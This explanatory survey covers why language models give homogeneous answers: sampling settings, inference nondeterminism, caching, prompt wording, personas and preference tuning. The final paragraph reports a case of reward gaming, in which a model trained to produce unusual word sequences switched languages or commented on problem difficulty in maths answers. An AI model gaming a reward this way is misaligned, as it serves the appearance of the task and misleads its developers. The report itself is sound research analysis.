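Randomness in the choice of tokens also doesn't guarantee variety in what a text is about. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models write 30-word stories about Black and White men and women. With five of the models, stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people. Lee and Jeon then calculated 1 − C for the next token at each position, using the 20 most likely tokens, and found little consistent difference between the groups. So one set of stories can be more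 uniform than another even when the tokens in both are chosen equally randomly. Lee and Jeon think this explains why an earlier attempt to remove the bias by changing the temperature failed.

### Top-p and min-p

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, to remove the unreliable tail of the distribution. If four answers have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 0.889 and 0.111, which raises C from 0.655 to 0.802. Top-p makes some rare answers impossible, whereas a low temperature only makes them rarer.

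Nguyen and colleagues introduced an alternative called min-p, which sets the cutoff in proportion to the most likely token:

cutoff = min-p setting × probability of the most likely token

In one example, a sentence describes a rainbow as the result of the "dispersion of" something. The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at a temperature of 1, but only 34.4% at 3. A top-p of 0.9 raises the 34.4% only to 38%, because it also keeps "water", "moisture" and many other poor choices. A min-p of 0.1 sets the cutoff at a tenth of the top probability, or 3.44%, which leaves only "light" at 81% and "sunlight" at 19%. When many words would fit, the top probability is lower, so the cutoff drops and more words remain.

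Discarding the least likely options cannot lower C for a single draw. If min-p adds variety, it must be indirectly, by keeping text readable at temperatures that would otherwise ruin it. C also depends on whether temperature or min-p is applied first. For the four answers above, applying a temperature of 2 and then a min-p of 0.1 keeps all four and gives a C of 0.364. Applying min-p first removes two of them and gives a C of 0.614.

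### The dispute over min-p

"Artificial Hivemind" (Jiang et al.) bases its call for changes in training on a test of min-p sampling, with min-p set to 0.1 and temperature to 2.0. Fewer pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.9 than under the study's usual settings, but 61.2% of pairs were still above 0.8.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity. If it doesn't, its failure here is weak evidence about other sampling methods. Two of the paper's authors had already argued this in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025).

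The earlier critique, by Schaeffer and colleagues, reanalyzed the ratings that Nguyen and colleagues had collected from people who compared texts for quality and diversity. The original analysis had left out a third of the scores, those for plain temperature sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues made 12 comparisons, testing min-p against plain sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of them. After a correction for the number of tests, it was significantly better in only one of the quality comparisons and none of the six diversity comparisons.

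Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study with different texts and settings. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p beat the other methods only at settings where it scored lower than it did at others. Someone who wanted the best and most varied text would not have chosen those settings.

Min-p may still have a small benefit that 53 raters were too few to establish. Its average score was higher in all 12 of the original comparisons, and the correction for multiple tests is strict. Regardless of min-p's effect, the Hivemind test also tested a high temperature, though the filter undid part of that temperature's effect. At T = 2, a min-p of 0.1 removes every token that was originally less than a hundredth as likely as the top one, so an unusual metaphor that started with such a token could not appear.

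The Hivemind study usually sampled with a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.9, which removes rare tokens. These settings are not extreme, although Jiang and colleagues call them "maximally aggressive sampling". The study shows that answers stay similar under two combinations of settings, but it doesn't rule out that other settings would make them more varied.

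### What users of a chat product get

People who use a chatbot's app usually can't set the temperature, and developers can no longer set it for some newer models. OpenRouter (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps only a fixed number of the most likely tokens). In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes an error message for a GPT-5 model that accepts only the default temperature of 1.

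To see how many models ignore the temperature setting, Parikh repeated the One-Word Census at a requested temperature of 0. For 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5, the answers were about as varied as before. Parikh classifies these models as ignoring the setting when served through OpenRouter.

The true number of models that ignore temperature may be lower. Parikh counted a model as responding to temperature only if the number of different answers per run, measured over four runs, fell by at least 0.05. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only about 1.2 different answers in eight runs, so its figure for four runs was at most about 0.30. The lowest possible figure is 0.25, so the model would barely have passed even by giving the same answer in all four runs. Irregular's results also show that Claude Opus 4.6 responded to temperature on Amazon's cloud service.

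The models that applied the narrower sampling settings mostly moved towards the consensus. WizardLM-2 had been one of the least conventional models in the original census, but its surprisal fell by 2.1 bits and it became the most conventional of all. Its unusual answers had come from wide sampling, and its most likely answers were ordinary. By contrast, a lower temperature would make Claude Fable 5 answer gouda more often, because gouda is already its most likely answer.

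Reasoning also made answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models for which Parikh could turn it off. Their average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default setting and 2.10 bits without reasoning, so a typical answer was about one and a half times as common among other models when reasoning was on. Surprisal measures agreement with other models, so these figures don't give the change in C for two users of the same model. They do show that a test without reasoning may not represent what users of a reasoning chatbot receive.

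### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

Even greedy decoding does not always give a C of 1 for identical prompts. In Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman test, it produced 80 different responses to the same prompt. This happened because the order in which a server adds numbers depends on how busy it is, and with rounding, a different order can change the sum.

If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000. Adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s together first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition can still change which of two almost tied tokens ranks higher.

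If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds especially large variation between answers in reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the chain of thought and sometimes the final answer.

Short answers are less likely to diverge because they contain fewer points where two tokens are nearly tied. The Feynman texts were all identical for the first 102 tokens, which is much longer than a toy name or a password. At temperature 0, users who send the same short request will therefore usually get the same answer, but users who ask for the same essay may not.

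Providers can remove the variation by fixing the order of the sums, but this slows the service. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the lab's improved method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own software. That software also lets developers fix each request's seed, which makes answers repeatable even at temperatures above 0.

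### Shared seeds and stored answers

A fixed seed can cause collisions regardless of how concentrated the model's probabilities are. If a provider with fully repeatable software used one seed for everybody, all users with the same prompt would get the same answer, even if the model had a million equally likely answers.

Response caching could do the same. A service that caches responses saves the answer to a request and sends it to the next person who asks the same thing. The two users then receive one draw twice, not two independent draws, so the match is not a collision in the sense used here and reveals nothing about C. If a share h of user pairs receive the same stored answer, and the other pairs get independent draws, the share of pairs that match is:

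observed match rate = h + (1 − h) × C

If the true collision rate C is 0.001 and 5% of pairs receive stored answers, the observed rate would be about 0.051, or 51 times C.

Prefix caching, a common way to speed up servers, does not cause collisions. It saves the model's calculations for the beginning of a prompt, such as a system prompt that all users share. The software still draws a new answer for each request, so the draws remain independent apart from small rounding effects.

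Researchers can sometimes rule out response caching by comparing the answers. Irregular's 50 identical requests produced 30 different passwords, so the service was not always returning its first answer. When a census model gives the same word eight times, the cause is harder to determine, because a stored answer and a very high probability for that word would produce the same result. Two independent 500-word essays, however, will almost never match exactly at an ordinary temperature, so an exact match at that length is a good reason to suspect a stored answer or a shared seed.

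## How prompt wording and personal context change the collision rate

Most measurements of collisions come from sending a model one prompt many times. Real users write their own requests, and many add details, such as who a toy is for. These details make two users less likely to send the same request, which tends to give them different answers. But details can also leave fewer good answers, so users who do send the same request may match more often. For example, changing "Name a fruit" to "Name a yellow fruit that you peel" reduces the answers that fit from hundreds to little besides a banana.

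### Matches between different prompts

The match rate across all users combines pairs with the same prompt and pairs with different prompts:

match rate = s × C_same + (1 − s) × C_diff

Here s is the chance that two users send identical prompts, so it is a collision probability for prompts instead of answers. C_same is the chance that their answers match when their prompts are identical, and C_diff is the chance that their answers match when their prompts differ.

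Suppose that 1% of pairs of users word their prompts identically (s = 0.01), that their answers match 13% of the time (C_same = 0.13, about the figure for Claude's passwords), and that answers to differently worded prompts match 2% of the time (C_diff = 0.02). The overall collision rate is then 0.0013 + 0.0198, or about 0.021, and 94% of the matches come from differently worded prompts. Halving C_same would lower the overall rate by only 3%, while halving C_diff would lower it by 47%. An experiment with a single prompt measures only C_same.

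The formula also shows when adding detail to a prompt reduces matches. Suppose everyone asks for a toy name in the same words, and two users match 5% of the time. Then each user adds one of 100 equally popular themes, such as dragons or trains, so s falls from 1 to 0.01. Fewer names suit each theme, so C_same rises from 0.05 to 0.40. If different themes never produce the same name, the match rate drops to 0.4%. If names for different themes still match 5% of the time, the overall rate rises slightly, to 5.35%.

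### How often people send the same prompt

Public chat logs give only a rough idea of s. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 5.81% of 13,197 prompts from WildChat were exact duplicates. The value of s also depends on how those duplicates are grouped. If each of the roughly 767 duplicates repeated a different prompt, two random entries would match about once in 114,000 tries. If they were all copies of one prompt, the rate would be about one in 300.

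Under a looser rule that compares three-word sequences, 31.32% of the prompts were near-duplicates. By the same calculation, the chance of a match is then between one in 21,000 and one in 10.

Many of the repeated prompts in WildChat may come from the same people. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports one prompt template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) attributes many identical templates in a larger release of WildChat to people who used the chatbot like a programming interface, for tasks such as translation. That release identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses, which don't reliably distinguish one person from another.

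People also repeat their own prompts. For *MeanCache* (2024), 20 regular ChatGPT users ran a program on their own query histories. On average, 31% of a participant's queries closely resembled one of their earlier queries. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports high rates of repeated prompts on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models, but some of those visitors may be reusing favorite test questions.

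Even a perfect count would only measure s for the whole log, and s for a particular task could be far higher. Two random entries in a log are mostly requests for different things, such as a translation and a joke, but two people who both want a joke are much more likely to type the same words. The 0.01 in the example above is therefore an assumption, and no public log seems able to confirm it.

### When rewording changes little

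If C_diff is close to C_same, the collision rate hardly depends on how often people send identical prompts. In their "Artificial Hivemind" study, Jiang and colleagues reworded a request for a metaphor about time in several ways, such as "Compose a metaphor centered around time". In the published examples from three models, every answer still compares time to a river.

Jiang and colleagues also reworded a request for a paragraph on how the internet shaped society. Across models and wordings, many answers begin "The internet has profoundly", followed by "transformed", "reshaped" or "impacted". They chose these examples to illustrate repetition and give no rate, so C_diff remains unknown even for these two requests.

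*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. The researchers asked 29 models for a solution to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each. The wordings swapped "best" for "most promising", for example, or "approach" for "solution". A language model extracted the key terms from the answers, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics, partly by hand and partly with software.

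They then calculated how often each topic came up under each wording. In the four commercial models they tested, popular topics such as renewable energy tended to appear in nearly every answer whatever the wording, while alternative economic systems hardly ever appeared. Two users who asked in different words would therefore usually both read about renewable energy. Counting a shared topic as a match is a loose test of sameness, since two answers can mention renewable energy and still recommend different policies.

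But sometimes changing a single term matters a great deal. When Parikh asked models to name a gemstone, 30% of the answers were diamond, 27% sapphire, 21% ruby and 14% emerald, so the collision probability was about 0.23. With "a precious stone" in the prompt instead, 88% of the answers were diamond, and the collision probability was at least 0.77. The "precious stone" results come from an earlier panel of 44 models, so the choice of models may explain some of the difference.

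For two prompts x and y, the chance of a match is the sum, over all answers, of the probability under x times the probability under y:

C_diff = p(a₁ | x) × p(a₁ | y) + p(a₂ | x) × p(a₂ | y) + …

If one user asks for a gemstone and another for a precious stone, both get diamond 26% of the time (0.30 × 0.88). Two users who both ask for a gemstone get the same answer less often than that. Different wording can therefore make a match more likely if the other person's wording strongly favors one answer.

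### Asking for something unusual

Users can try to avoid the common answer by asking for an unusual one, but many may still get the same answer. When Parikh asked the 44 models to "Name an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits, compared with four for the plain prompt. Durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%, and the top three fruits together made up 84%.

These shares give a collision probability of about 0.32, or roughly three effective answers. The probability is at least 0.69 for the plain fruit prompt, where apple made up 83% of the answers from the full panel. Asking for an unusual fruit cut the match rate by more than half, but two people who do so still match about a third of the time. They are much less likely to match someone who used the plain prompt, because that person usually gets "apple".

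*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports a larger test of this kind. The critics took the request "Write a metaphor about" a given topic and tried five other phrasings:

- asking for a "creative" metaphor
- asking for an original, memorable one that avoids clichés
- asking for inspiration from an unexpected domain
- telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
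- telling it to consider what most models would write, then choose a different approach

All five phrasings made the embeddings more varied, in tests with the same 15 models and 12 topics as the other tests. One measure, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. With the poet prompt, it rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for answers pooled from all 15. The phrasings also changed answer length, but the phrasing with the largest gain gave the shortest answers, so length doesn't explain the result.

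Because new vocabulary alone can spread out embeddings, the critics again had a language model sort answers by their main idea. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest phrasings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. By those figures, two answers would share an idea at least 30% of the time with the plain wording and at least 25% of the time with the new phrasings.

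The share of answers that did not fit any one idea also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these answers may contain new ideas that the sorting missed, in which case the phrasings worked better than the count suggests. Others may be muddled. The critics did not establish whether the metaphors were good.

This experiment compares the collision rate when everyone uses the plain prompt with the rate when everyone uses the same improved prompt. It doesn't measure how often a user of the poet prompt would match a user of the plain one. That rate would matter more to someone who hopes to stand out by adding "avoid clichés" to a request.

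A provider could instead put such an instruction in the system prompt, so users would not have to do anything, but the evidence that this works is weaker. NoveltyBench found that a system prompt asking for novelty only slightly increased the number of distinct answers.

### Verbalized sampling

Another approach is to ask for several answers at once. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed also asking the model for a numerical probability for each answer. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led NoveltyBench.) Their standard prompt requests five responses sampled at random from the full distribution. A variant requests only responses with a probability below 0.10.

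Zhang and colleagues think a model's most likely reply depends on the form of the request. If a user asks for one joke about coffee, the most likely reply is the joke the model produces most often. If the user asks for a set of jokes with probabilities, the most likely reply is a set that should reflect the range of jokes in the model's training data. They think this range survives preference tuning, even though raters prefer familiar text and so push the model toward typical answers.

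In one check, Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to name US states and give a probability for each. Its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked directly for a state, models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

The story prompt supplied the opening "Without a goodbye". Three examples from direct requests all continue with a woman called Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story is about an email from a friend, another is about the last star going out, and a third is about a disc jockey who collapses mid-song.

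Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests, as measured by embeddings. The gain was larger for larger models, and raising the temperature could increase variety further. Quality stayed about the same overall but dropped somewhat in smaller models. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how different the two answers in a pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

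| Task | One answer per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Just asking for five responses at once produced 93% of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, so the probabilities seem to have mattered for stories.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a later paper, reports less favorable results for verbalized sampling, which did about as well as a plain request for all the answers to a question, or worse. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the correct ones and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Adding probabilities to the plain request lowered GPT-4o's coverage to 87.2% but raised the Llama model's to 93.8%,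 so the benefit of asking for probabilities probably depends on the model and the task.

None of these tests measures collisions between users. For the creative tasks, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers in six lists of five and compared them with one another. Only 60 of the 435 pairs come from the same list. If answers from different lists had been as alike as direct answers, pairs within a list would have had to be five to nine times as far apart as direct answers to produce the reported gains. Some of the extra variety is therefore probably between lists, which is the kind that would make different users' answers differ, but the results don't show how much.

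The match rate also depends on what people do with the list. Suppose a model gives everyone the same five jokes, with stated probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. If all users take the first joke, they always match. If software draws one joke for each user according to the stated probabilities, C is about 0.42. If users choose uniformly at random, C is 0.20. If users read all five and pick their favorites, they may share tastes, so the real rate could be anywhere between 0.20 and 1.

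Peter and colleagues tried a related method, telling the four commercial models to brainstorm very different climate solutions before giving one answer. This made renewable energy somewhat less dominant, but social and economic reforms still rarely appeared, and clean transportation came up less often.

### Personas, profiles and memory

Some chatbots store facts about their users and add them to the model's input. Two people who type the same words then effectively send different prompts, so s is close to zero and the match rate comes almost entirely from C_diff. Whether the stored facts lead to different answers for different users depends on how strongly they affect the output.

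The closest evidence comes from experiments in which models play invented people. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, political ideology and hobbies. Eight models played each persona while answering a personality questionnaire and rating 131 ethical scenarios, both on five-point scales. The table shows the average effective number of answers (1/C) per question for five of the models and for 2,058 real people.

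| Respondents | Personality | Ethical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3.69 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B | 1.36 | 4.27 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 4.49 | 2.86 |

With Qwen3 4B, two different personas gave an ethical scenario the same rating at least 83% of the time. On 17 of the scenarios, all 1,144 personas gave the same rating. Some of this agreement may be reasonable, and there are no human ratings to check it against. But political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ethical ratings, so telling a model that someone is conservative or liberal hardly affected its ratings.

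The three general-purpose models in the table came closer to human variety on the personality questions than on the ethical ones. One likely reason is that the personas specified traits the questionnaire measures, such as high or low extraversion. Personal details may therefore make answers differ between users mainly when they bear directly on the request. CoSER-Llama, which has extra training for role-play, showed the opposite pattern, choosing the middle option for 84% of the personality answers but using almost the whole scale for the ethical ones.

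Xiao and colleagues sampled combinations of attributes, so their personas don't match the mix of people in a real population. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely narrowed the gap with real people.

*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) reports that more varied sets of personas are associated with more varied responses. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that the variety of responses also depended on how the prompt introduced a persona. Using a name or an interview format generally increased variety, but the differences between formats were mostly modest.

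There is little direct evidence on how real users' profiles and memory affect the collision rate. In all these experiments the model answers as the persona, whereas a chatbot with memory answers the user, and the information it has stored may not be relevant to the request. For example, a joke need not depend on the user's job. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts contained no information about users, which may have made the answers less varied than those real people get.

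To test memory's effect directly, researchers could send the same request several times from each of many real accounts, with memory on and then off. If memory personalizes answers, those from different accounts should match less often when it is on. Answers within one account might match more often, because the stored facts narrow the range of answers that suit that person. Sending the request only once per account in each setting would miss this second effect.

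## Why preference tuning can concentrate answers

Prompts and sampling settings work with the probabilities a model learned in training, and preference tuning changes those probabilities. The standard method can turn a slight difference in people's ratings of answers into a large difference in how often users see each one.

### Reward minus a penalty

The reward in preference tuning is usually a score that predicts people's ratings. A model that pursued reward alone could forget how to write coherently. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the same model as it was before this stage. Training tries to maximize:

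average reward − β × KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference model

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

new p(a) = reference p(a) × exp(reward of a / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

DPO fits a solution of the same form, as Skobelev and colleagues note.

Suppose the model that names a toy "Whirly" 50% of the time, "Brickfan" 30% and "Gusty" 20% is tuned with β = 0.1. If all three names get the same reward, their probabilities grow by the same factor, the rescaling cancels it, and C stays at 0.38. If "Whirly" gets 1.0 and the other two get 0.8, the probability of "Whirly" grows by a factor of e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, relative to each of the others. The new probabilities are 88%, 7% and 5%, and C rises to 0.78.

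The table shows how the result depends on β when the rewards stay at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8.

| β | Share of "Whirly" | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.96 |

A gap of 0.2 is small. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + e^−gap). With a gap of 0.2, raters prefer "Whirly" to each rival 55% of the time. So a name that raters only slightly prefer can end up with nearly nine-tenths of the output.

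Tuning can also lower C if raters prefer the rarer answers by the right amount. If "Brickfan" scored about 0.05 higher than "Whirly", and "Gusty" about 0.09 higher, all three names would become equally likely and C would drop to 0.33.

### When a concentrated solution is optimal

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out what a model would look like if training solved this objective perfectly. They found two common situations in which the perfect solution gives nearly all the probability to one answer. (They compare models with an ideal that covers all good answers, not with people.)

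The first is a weak penalty combined with unequal rewards. With a penalty weight β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as a rival that was equally probable before tuning.

In the second situation, several good answers earn the same reward but start with very different probabilities. This is typical of mathematics, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Equal rewards leave the ratio between two answers unchanged, whatever β is. Suppose a model gives correct solution A 30% of the time, correct solution B 2% of the time, and thousands of different wrong solutions otherwise, so its C is about 0.09. Training with a weak penalty removes the wrong solutions, leaving A at 94% and B at 6%, and C rises to 0.88. Users benefit because the wrong solutions are gone,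 but A is still 15 times as likely as B.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model to produce a random number, either 1 or 2. Both numbers earned the full reward. All but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up producing only one of the two numbers. It was usually 1, which the original model already produced more often.

This is more concentrated than the formula predicts, unless the original model hardly ever chose the other number. Any run that settled on 2 also reversed the original preference. The training process must therefore add some concentration, and a weak penalty does little to prevent it. If the reference model splits evenly between the two numbers, the penalty for always answering 1 is only β × ln 2. With a β of 0.001, that is about 0.0007, compared with a reward of 1.

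Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good but improbable answers. It picks the good answer that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, then gives every answer above a quality threshold this reward:

new reward = anchor's reward + β × ln(anchor's reference probability / answer's reference probability)

With a β of 0.1, this gives the toy names the same bonuses of 0.05 and 0.09 that made all three equally likely. In the test with two numbers, many MARA runs trained the model to produce both almost equally often.

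The gains were smaller on creative requests. A small Qwen model gave 4.01 distinct answers on average before training, 3.96 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 4.14 and 4.62 with two versions of MARA. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25. An embedding-based measure of variety showed no improvement over ordinary training. This may be because MARA evens out the probabilities of individual texts rather than of ideas, so a joke with a thousand acceptable wordings would get a thousand times the probability of a joke with only one.

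### Disagreement about the penalty

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the same kind of penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. An answer with a probability of 10^−43 meets that standard, although in practice no user would see it. The proof doesn't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues because its standard is weaker than theirs.

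*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximizing average reward and treats the penalty as an offset that developers must tune carefully. Its remedy divides each answer's reward by the answer's probability, which makes answers appear in proportion to their rewards. The toy names would get 38%, 31% and 31%, for a C of 0.34. Used alone, this rule could produce a lot of poor text, because a thousand bad answers with a reward of 0.01 each would together appear about four times as often as the three good names.

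*Beyond Mode Collapse* instead attributes the problem to the direction of the KL divergence. Many researchers believe that the usual "reverse" form, which averages over the tuned model's own answers, favors a single peak, and that the "forward" form covers every peak. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this belief holds for distributions too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model can fit many peaks, so the rewards, the reference probabilities and β matter more than the direction of the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also proposes a new target distribution, which may explain any added variety better than the change of direction.

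### Typicality bias

So far, the rewards in these examples have been arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed verbalized sampling, argue that real rewards systematically favor common answers because people like familiar, predictable text. They call this typicality bias and model it as:

reward = true quality + α × ln(reference probability)

Putting this reward into the solution above gives:

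new p(a) = reference p(a)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality of a / β), rescaled

If α is positive, the exponent is above 1, which has the same effect as applying a temperature below 1 to whole answers instead of tokens. Suppose the three toy names are equally good and α equals β, so the exponent is 2. Squaring and rescaling their probabilities gives 66%, 24% and 11%, so C rises from 0.38 to 0.50. This can happen even if raters don't think "Whirly" is a better name, as long as they find it more familiar.

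To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and calculated how likely each answer was under two large base models. The likelier answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. A difference of one standard deviation in likelihood multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47.

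Likely text may also be clearer or more complete than unlikely text, even when both are rated equally correct. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which generated text was worse when it was very likely or very unlikely, so some of the preference for likely text is probably justified.

The estimate of α also can't be used directly in the formula, which takes the log probability of a whole answer, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log probability per token. If raters respond to that average, the effect shrinks as answers get longer. With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the exponent would be about 2.4 for a four-token name and 1.06 for a 100-token paragraph. Typicality bias might therefore matter most for the short answers that collide most often, although nobody has tested this on names.

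In a second check, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. This check is weaker evidence about human taste because it didn't match answers for correctness, and GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in one of the four datasets.

Developers often use models as raters too, which could strengthen the bias if tuned models gave higher ratings to increasingly predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds that tuning makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how it rates writing. However, *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that some reward models give higher scores to the recognizable styles of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose outputs are common in public preference data. If several companies trained on such data, their models could drift toward the same styles.

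### Merging raters who disagree

A single reward also doesn't show why raters disagree. If 55% of raters prefer one joke to another, everyone may have a slight preference for it, or 55% may love it and 45% may hate it. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.2 in both cases. If the two jokes were equally likely before tuning, the model produces the majority's joke 88% of the time with a β of 0.1, and 55% of the time, matching the raters' split, with a β of 1.

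With more than two answers, the winner may be one that few people like best. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier research showing that merging raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. In this invented example, 100 people rank three jokes:

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Pun | Story | Insult |
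| 45 | Insult | Story | Pun |
| 10 | Story | Pun | Insult |

The story gets 110 points, the pun 100 and the insult 90. If a reward model learned from all these comparisons, and tuning started from equal probabilities with a β of 0.1, the model would tell the story about 75% of the time, even though only 10% of the raters like it best. C would be 0.61, compared with 0.42 if each rater told their own favorite.

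Users sometimes want a compromise, since nobody ranked the story last. But more data would not make the model reflect the two large groups, because the single score no longer contains information about them.

### How reward models handle equally good answers

To measure disagreement, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 judgements of answers to 50 open-ended requests for their "Artificial Hivemind" study. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers. Most such datasets have only a few judgements per item, too few to show whether people have opposing preferences or no strong preference. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and on some pairs they split almost evenly.

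Jiang and colleagues compared the average human judgements with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models whose scores were based on how predictable each answer was. All three types of score correlated less with the human averages when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed strongly about them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people consider equally good. If so, the tuning objective would turn those accidental differences in score into large differences in how often the tuned model gives each answer.

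The lower correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because correlations usually fall when the items are more alike, even if the scorer is just as accurate. For example, if a scorer's errors are as large as the usual spread in quality, its correlation with true quality is 0.71 over all answers but only 0.45 over a subset with half that spread. A more direct test would measure how far apart a reward model's scores are for answers with the same average human rating, and compare that gap with β.

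### Training for variety as well as quality

Some newer methods reward variety during training. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced DivPO, which changes only the examples used for DPO. Ordinary DPO typically contrasts the highest-scoring answer in a sample with the lowest-scoring one, while DivPO contrasts the most unusual good answer with the most common poor one.

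Lanchantin and colleagues asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to invent people by giving a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. DivPO made these details up to 30% more varied than the original model did, and up to 46% more varied than DPO trained on freshly generated answers did. Training on fresh answers made DPO's loss of variety worse, because the training examples became more alike as the model's answers did.

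In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) include diversity in the reward. Their method, DARLING, samples several answers to each prompt and uses a classifier to identify which ones mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes make the same pun and the other two are distinct, the two that share a pun each get two-thirds of their quality score, while the others get their full scores.

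The table compares DARLING with other methods, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against the average of its group. The first two columns of figures give NoveltyBench scores and the minimum collision probabilities they imply. The win rate comes from a separate test judged by GPT-4o.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Distinct answers | Minimum C | Win rate |
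|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 10% | 31.9% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 43% | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 16% | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 10% | 55.2% |

Training for quality alone raised the minimum collision probability from about 10% to 43%. DARLING avoided that rise and had the highest win rate. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, DARLING raised the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26. In one example, that model recommended Amazon all four times for a leather wallet before DARLING, and Fossil, Coach and Bellroy (twice) afterward.

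NoveltyBench probably overstates DARLING's variety, because both use classifiers trained on the same human judgements. DARLING needs this extra classifier to run. On a set of hard prompts, it scored 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for ordinary GRPO, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A version that needed less computation and rewarded unusual word sequences gave only 3.59 distinct answers. In mathematics, the model exploited that reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

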